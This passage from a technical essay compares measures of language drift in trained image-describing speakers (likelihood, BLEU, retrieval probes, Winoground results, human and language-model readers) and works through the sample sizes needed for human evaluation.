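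Low reference overlap is a much more reliable warning of lost meaning for a whole test set than for a single message. Lavie and colleagues tested whether metrics could identify catastrophic translations, those that people rated below 10 out of 100. Even with the best possible cut-off, BLEU reached an F1 of only 18 percent for Serbian and 39 percent for Bhojpuri, whereas a second human annotator reached 86 and 78 percent.

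### What each score can rule out

If a speaker's messages have about the same NLL as human messages on the same subject, they can't be mostly garbled, unless the speaker trained on a similar score. The messages could still be false, and the speaker could still be sending the same few sentences for every picture.

A stable BLEU score rules out a wholesale change of vocabulary or grammar, but not changes in the meanings of some words. At the rate calculated above, a speaker scoring 27.18 could give new meanings to about 13 nouns as common as "child" before losing three points. A large fall shows that the language has changed, but it doesn't show whether the change is in grammar, meaning or only style.

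Likelihood and reference overlap can't certify meaning even when used together. "The woman with the dog observes the man in the red hat" is ordinary English and gets the same BLEU score as the correct sentence, so a speaker that reversed every such description could pass both tests.

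## What image tests and human readers add

A picture shows whether the man is watching the woman or the woman is watching the man, so a test that includes the picture should catch the reversed sentence that likelihood and BLEU miss. But most image-text models are poor at this. They can usually detect a noun that doesn't fit, but they often can't tell who is doing what to whom. People can, though what we can learn from their answers depends on the question they are asked.

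### Two forms of grounding probe

A retrieval probe ranks several pictures by how well they fit a message, while an image-conditional language model measures how likely a message is given its own picture, $\log p(m \mid i)$. Both scores depend on which message goes with which picture. Shuffling a speaker's messages among the pictures would lower success in the 20-picture retrieval test to about 5 percent, but it would not change the messages' average likelihood under a text-only language model.

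The two forms differ in how much the wording counts. "A dog is riding a skateboard" is an unlikely sentence even for a picture of exactly that. Suppose its log-likelihood is −20 given the right picture and −30 given any other, while "a girl is standing" scores −8 given its own picture and −9 given the others. The conditional likelihood favours the bland sentence. A retrieval test compares the same message across $K$ pictures, and if all are equally likely beforehand, the probability of the right one is

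$$p(i \mid m) = \frac{p(m \mid i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} p(m \mid j)}.$$

With 20 pictures, this is above 0.99 for the skateboard and about 0.13 for the girl. A captioning model can therefore also serve as a retrieval probe if one runs it on the distractors as well.

### A wrong word that finds the right picture

Picking one picture out of 20 takes only $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits of information. A caption usually carries more than that, so some of its words can be wrong without affecting the result.

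A simple ranker that counts how many content words fit each picture might receive the message "A girl is feeding a kettle by the pond".

| Picture | Words that fit, with "kettle" | Words that fit, with "duck" |
|---|---|---|
| Target: a girl feeding a duck by a pond | 3 | 4 |
| A kitchen with a kettle | 1 | 0 |
| A boy fishing in a pond | 1 | 1 |
| The same girl feeding a swan by the same pond | 3 | 3 |

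If the distractors are like the pictures of the kitchen and the boy, using the wrong word doesn't affect the result. With the swan picture in the set, "kettle" produces a tie, while "duck" still identifies the target. Harder distractors help only if they differ from the target in what the drifted word describes, and someone looking for unknown changes of meaning doesn't know which word has drifted.

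This ranker would also give a perfect score to "a duck is feeding a girl". Real image-text models behave more like this ranker than one might expect.

### Blindness to word order and relations

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models could choose between an image's true caption and the same caption with its two objects exchanged. For an image of a horse eating grass, a model called BLIP gave "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81 percent. Across all relations, BLIP and CLIP were each right 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On "to the left of" and "to the right of", with 7,741 cases each, all four models tested scored between 49 and 52 percent, so an image test that used them would not detect a speaker that swapped "left" and "right".

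BLIP and CLIP can often find the right picture without grammatical word order. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words in each caption, BLIP still ranked the right picture first out of 1,000 in 77.0 percent of cases, compared with 86.9 percent for intact captions. CLIP fell further, from 59.1 to 42.3 percent. So a retrieval probe can miss severe structural drift as well.

Training on reordered captions and very similar pictures raised CLIP's score on relations from 59 to 80 percent, but its score on left and right stayed at 50. Some of the improvement may come from the text alone, since a model can reject "the grass is eating the horse" without the picture because grass doesn't eat. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) reports that gains from such training often don't carry over to slightly different tasks.

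*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) is a test that is harder to pass on plausibility alone. Each of its 400 items has two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". The first score requires choosing the right caption for each picture, the second requires choosing the right picture for each caption, and the group score requires both.

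| Reader | Right caption for each picture | Right picture for each caption | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| CLIP | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| VSE++, trained on Flickr30k | 20.0% | 5.0% | 2.8% |
| SigLIP-SO400M, tested in 2026 | 37.3% | 16.5% | 12.3% |

Lu and colleagues trained the image ranker for their relay using the VSE++ loss function and a similar network. The ranker's retrieval score can show that a speaker has lost its nouns, but it is weak evidence about anything that depends on word order.

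The last row comes from *Where Compositionality Hides* (Anudeep and Poddar, 2026), which tested five CLIP and SigLIP models and found group scores between 7 and 12 percent. The models did worst at choosing a picture for a caption, which is the comparison a retrieval probe makes. One reason is that one picture can score higher than the other on both captions. Suppose picture A scores 0.30 with its own caption and 0.28 with the other, while picture B scores 0.25 with its own and 0.23 with the other. The correct pairings have a higher total than the wrong ones (0.55 against 0.51), but the model chooses A for both captions. This pattern accounted for 60 to 64 percent of the failures to choose the right pictures, depending on the model.

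Removing what the two captions have in common from each picture's representation raised the group scores to between 28 and 37 percent. *Test-Time Matching* (2025) argues more strongly that the usual score understates what models can do, and raises one SigLIP model from 10.25 to 67 percent by matching both captions to both pictures jointly. But guessing gets half of such matches right, so 67 percent is only 17 points above chance. Both corrections need a second caption, which a researcher studying drift could supply by editing the speaker's message, for example by replacing "punk" with "child", and then check which version fits the picture better.

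Harder distractors can stop a probe from accepting wrong words, but if they are too hard, the probe may fail even on correct messages. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) introduced 1,776 pairs of synthetic pictures that differ by a single edit, such as the colour of one tin. It tested 22 models that, like CLIP, convert the picture and the text separately into lists of numbers, and all of them scored at or below chance. Running a probe on human captions with the same distractors would show whether a given set is too easy or too hard.

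Models that process the picture and the text together may do better. *BEiTScore* (2026) introduces a caption metric of this kind and reports that it beats FLAVA and VinVL on Winoground. Both are weak baselines, since neither had a group score above 14.5 percent in the original test.

A probe's blind spots matter more once a speaker is trained to raise the probe's score. If shuffling the words of a caption barely changes the score, training on that score does little to preserve word order. Training can also reward odd text, such as the double spaces and bare coordinates sent by the picture-describing speakers of 2026.

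### A retriever that understood captions people couldn't use

A captioner and a listener can communicate in ways that people don't understand, even if the two models never trained together. In *Communication breakdown*, Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues (2022) took ten similar frames from a video scene and gave a retriever built on CLIP a caption of one of them, the target. People who had seen all ten frames wrote some of the captions to set the target apart. The others came from ClipCap, an existing captioner that saw only the target.

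Over 1,872 sets, the retriever found the target 27.9 percent of the time with ClipCap's captions and 17.4 percent of the time with the human ones. Guessing would find it 10 percent of the time. The researchers then gave 1,044 of the sets to 36 people.

| Who chose the picture | Human captions | ClipCap's captions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54.3% | 12.8% |
| CLIP retriever | 16.3% | 50.0% |

The retriever's 50 percent is by design, because the researchers included every set it had solved with ClipCap's captions and an equal number it hadn't. If people did about as well on the remaining sets, the retriever's real advantage with these captions would be about 15 points, not 37. The 54.3 percent may also be slightly high, since the researchers replaced participants whose scores on human captions were unusually low.

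Neither adjustment changes the main finding. A person would conclude that the human captions were far better, and the retriever's scores put ClipCap's ahead.

ClipCap's captions helped the retriever find the target frame, even though they look too vague to be useful. ClipCap described one frame as "A person holding a water bottle with a dog in it." The retriever might only have ruled out the frames furthest from the target, so Dessì and colleagues repeated the test with just the target and its two nearest neighbours. The retriever still succeeded 48.7 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. When two targets were adjacent or one frame apart, ClipCap gave them different captions in 93.7 percent of cases, and some of those differences evidently helped the retriever distinguish the frames.

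This isn't language drift, because neither system was trained to maximize a reward. Both relied on CLIP's image encoder, which may explain how the captions carried information that people couldn't use, but the researchers don't know how the retriever extracted it. They tested only one captioner, one retriever and one dataset.

The result is still a serious reason for caution about replacing people with a model. A frozen listener can't adapt to a speaker, but if the two share a component or training data, it may already interpret the speaker's messages in ways that people don't. Lazaridou and colleagues' fixed listener scored within a few points of people for most speakers, but we know this only because people played the same game.

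### Fluency, adequacy and success

A fluency rater sees only the message and judges its English. An adequacy rater also sees the picture or the source text and judges whether the message is faithful to it. In a test of success, the reader acts on the message, for example by choosing a picture.

Speakers can rank differently on fluency and adequacy. In the relay, Lu and colleagues asked people which of two translations was better. Readers preferred supervised self-play to the pre-game speaker 60 percent of the time when they could see the French source, but only 31 percent of the time when they could not. The first result could easily be chance ($p = 0.18$). The second is harder to attribute to chance if the 638 comparisons were spread evenly over the ten pairings. The game seems to have made the translations more accurate but less natural, and a single rating of "quality" would not show both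 changes.

Adequacy ratings are the most direct test for semantic drift, but they miss pragmatic drift. "Mike has a hat" is fluent and true of both pictures, so it would get top marks for each. Winoground's human baseline gives some evidence of this. Thrush and colleagues showed people one picture and one caption at a time and asked whether they matched. All ten judges accepted "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both pictures, although the experts who wrote the item thought it fitted one better. On items that depended on such preferences, the human group score was only 41 percent. The researchers expect people to do better if they see both pictures and both captions together.

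A human reader's success at the task can reveal pragmatic drift because the reader faces the same choice as the trained listener. It is less sensitive to structural and semantic drift. A person who reads "girl girl feed kettle pond" will choose correctly if no other picture has a girl by a pond, so when the distractors are easy, people too can succeed despite wrong words.

### How many judgments a test needs

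Suppose people succeed with one speaker at a rate $p_1$ and with another at $p_2$. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each speaker needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

independent judgments. That is about 680 per speaker for 85 against 90 percent, and about 900 for 80 against 85. With 400 per speaker, the number that Lazaridou and colleagues collected, a test would detect a true five-point difference only about half the time. A non-significant difference of that size therefore doesn't show that two speakers are equally clear.

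Using the same pictures for both speakers can reduce the number of pictures needed. If the two speakers' results differ on 15 percent of the pictures, about 470 pictures are enough, each judged once per speaker. Different people should judge the two speakers' versions, since someone who has already seen a picture pair may remember it.

Long sessions have the opposite effect when separate groups judge the two speakers, because some people are more careful than others. If $k$ is the number of judgments per person and $\rho$ the correlation between judgments by the same person, the number of judgments required grows by a factor of $1 + (k-1)\rho$. With a correlation of only 0.02, a test that would otherwise need 680 judgments needs about 1,460 if each person makes 58, as in the video experiment, and about 800 if each makes ten. Most of this increase disappears if each person judges both speakers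 the same number of times.

Adding more judges can't make up for training each speaker only once. More judges measure that one speaker more precisely, but another run of the same training might produce a speaker whose language is clearer or stranger.

### Readers who learn the speaker's habits

The longer people play with one speaker, the more easily they can mistake its private code for clear English. Suppose their success rate starts at 70 percent and rises by one point per round until it reaches 90. People who play four rounds each will average 71.5 percent, and people who play 50 will average about 86. In the longer test, the same speaker looks almost as clear as a good human describer.

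People learn a speaker's code fastest when they find out after each round whether they were right, so a test of drift should withhold that information. GuessWhich revealed the answer and capped the number of games per player instead. Another option is to report success by round, since the first few rounds show how well a stranger understands the speaker and any later rise shows how much of the code people can learn.

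Mixing several speakers in a session makes each one's habits harder to learn, but it can introduce other biases. Lazaridou and colleagues used one session for the captioners and rerankers and another for the speakers whose captioning weights had changed during reward training. Judges in the second session saw much more broken English. They may have grown used to it or stopped trying, so comparisons between the two groups are less reliable than comparisons within each group.

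### Language models as readers

Using a language model to rate fluency or adequacy, or to play the listener, costs far less than using people, but the evidence on whether models agree with people is mixed. GPT-4.1's results in the 2025 WMT evaluation suggest that a model is more useful for comparing speakers than for finding the messages that people would misread. Models can also mistake difficult text for illegible text, as GPT-4o did with some reasoning traces.

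Raw agreement can make a model reader look better than it is. Two readers who each succeed 85 percent of the time, with unrelated mistakes, agree on

$$0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.745$$

of the items. An agreement rate of 75 percent would therefore be no evidence that the model finds the same messages confusing.

A model that agrees with human readers 90 percent of the time still leaves most of the human judging to be done. One can run the model on a large test set, have people judge a small sample of it, and correct the model's success rate by the average difference between human and model results on that sample. If the model and the human readers each succeed 85 percent of the time, the variance per human judgment is about 0.10, compared with 0.13 for human judgments alone. This reduces the number of human judgments needed by about a fifth, or by a little over a third with the best possible weighting.

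A model that agrees with human readers on ordinary text may also not agree with them on drifted text. The video experiment suggests a better check, which is to test the model and people on both human-written messages and the speaker's. If the model finds the speaker's messages clearer than the human-written ones, but people find them much less clear, it can't replace human readers, however well it does elsewhere. Choosing a reader from a different model family than the speaker should lower this risk, but models trained on similar text may still share habits.

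### What each measure detects

In the table, "confuses" means that the score responds to this kind of drift but can change in the same way for another reason.

| Measure | Structural drift | Semantic drift | Pragmatic drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of messages | Detects severe cases; confuses mild ones with a change of style | Misses plausible falsehoods | Misses |
| RealNLL | Confuses with narrower wording | Confuses with narrower wording; misses a few changed words | Misses |
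| BLEU | Detects severe cases; confuses mild ones with paraphrase | Confuses with paraphrase; misses a few changed words | Misses |
| Image retrieval | Mostly misses | Detects wrong nouns if the distractors are suitable; misses many relations | Misses, unless it uses the game's own pictures |
| Image-conditional likelihood | Confuses with false content | Confuses with unusual wording | Misses |
| Fixed listener | Misses if key words survive | Confuses with vague messages | Detects some cases, if people confirm its readings |
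| Human fluency ratings | Detects | Misses plausible falsehoods | Misses |
| Human adequacy ratings | Confuses with false content | Detects | Misses |
| Human success | Misses if key words survive | Confuses with vague messages; misses errors that don't affect the choice | Detects if the messages are known to be fluent and true |
| Language model as reader | Detects broken text; confuses it with difficult text | Detects some cases if given the picture or source | Confuses with its own reading habits |
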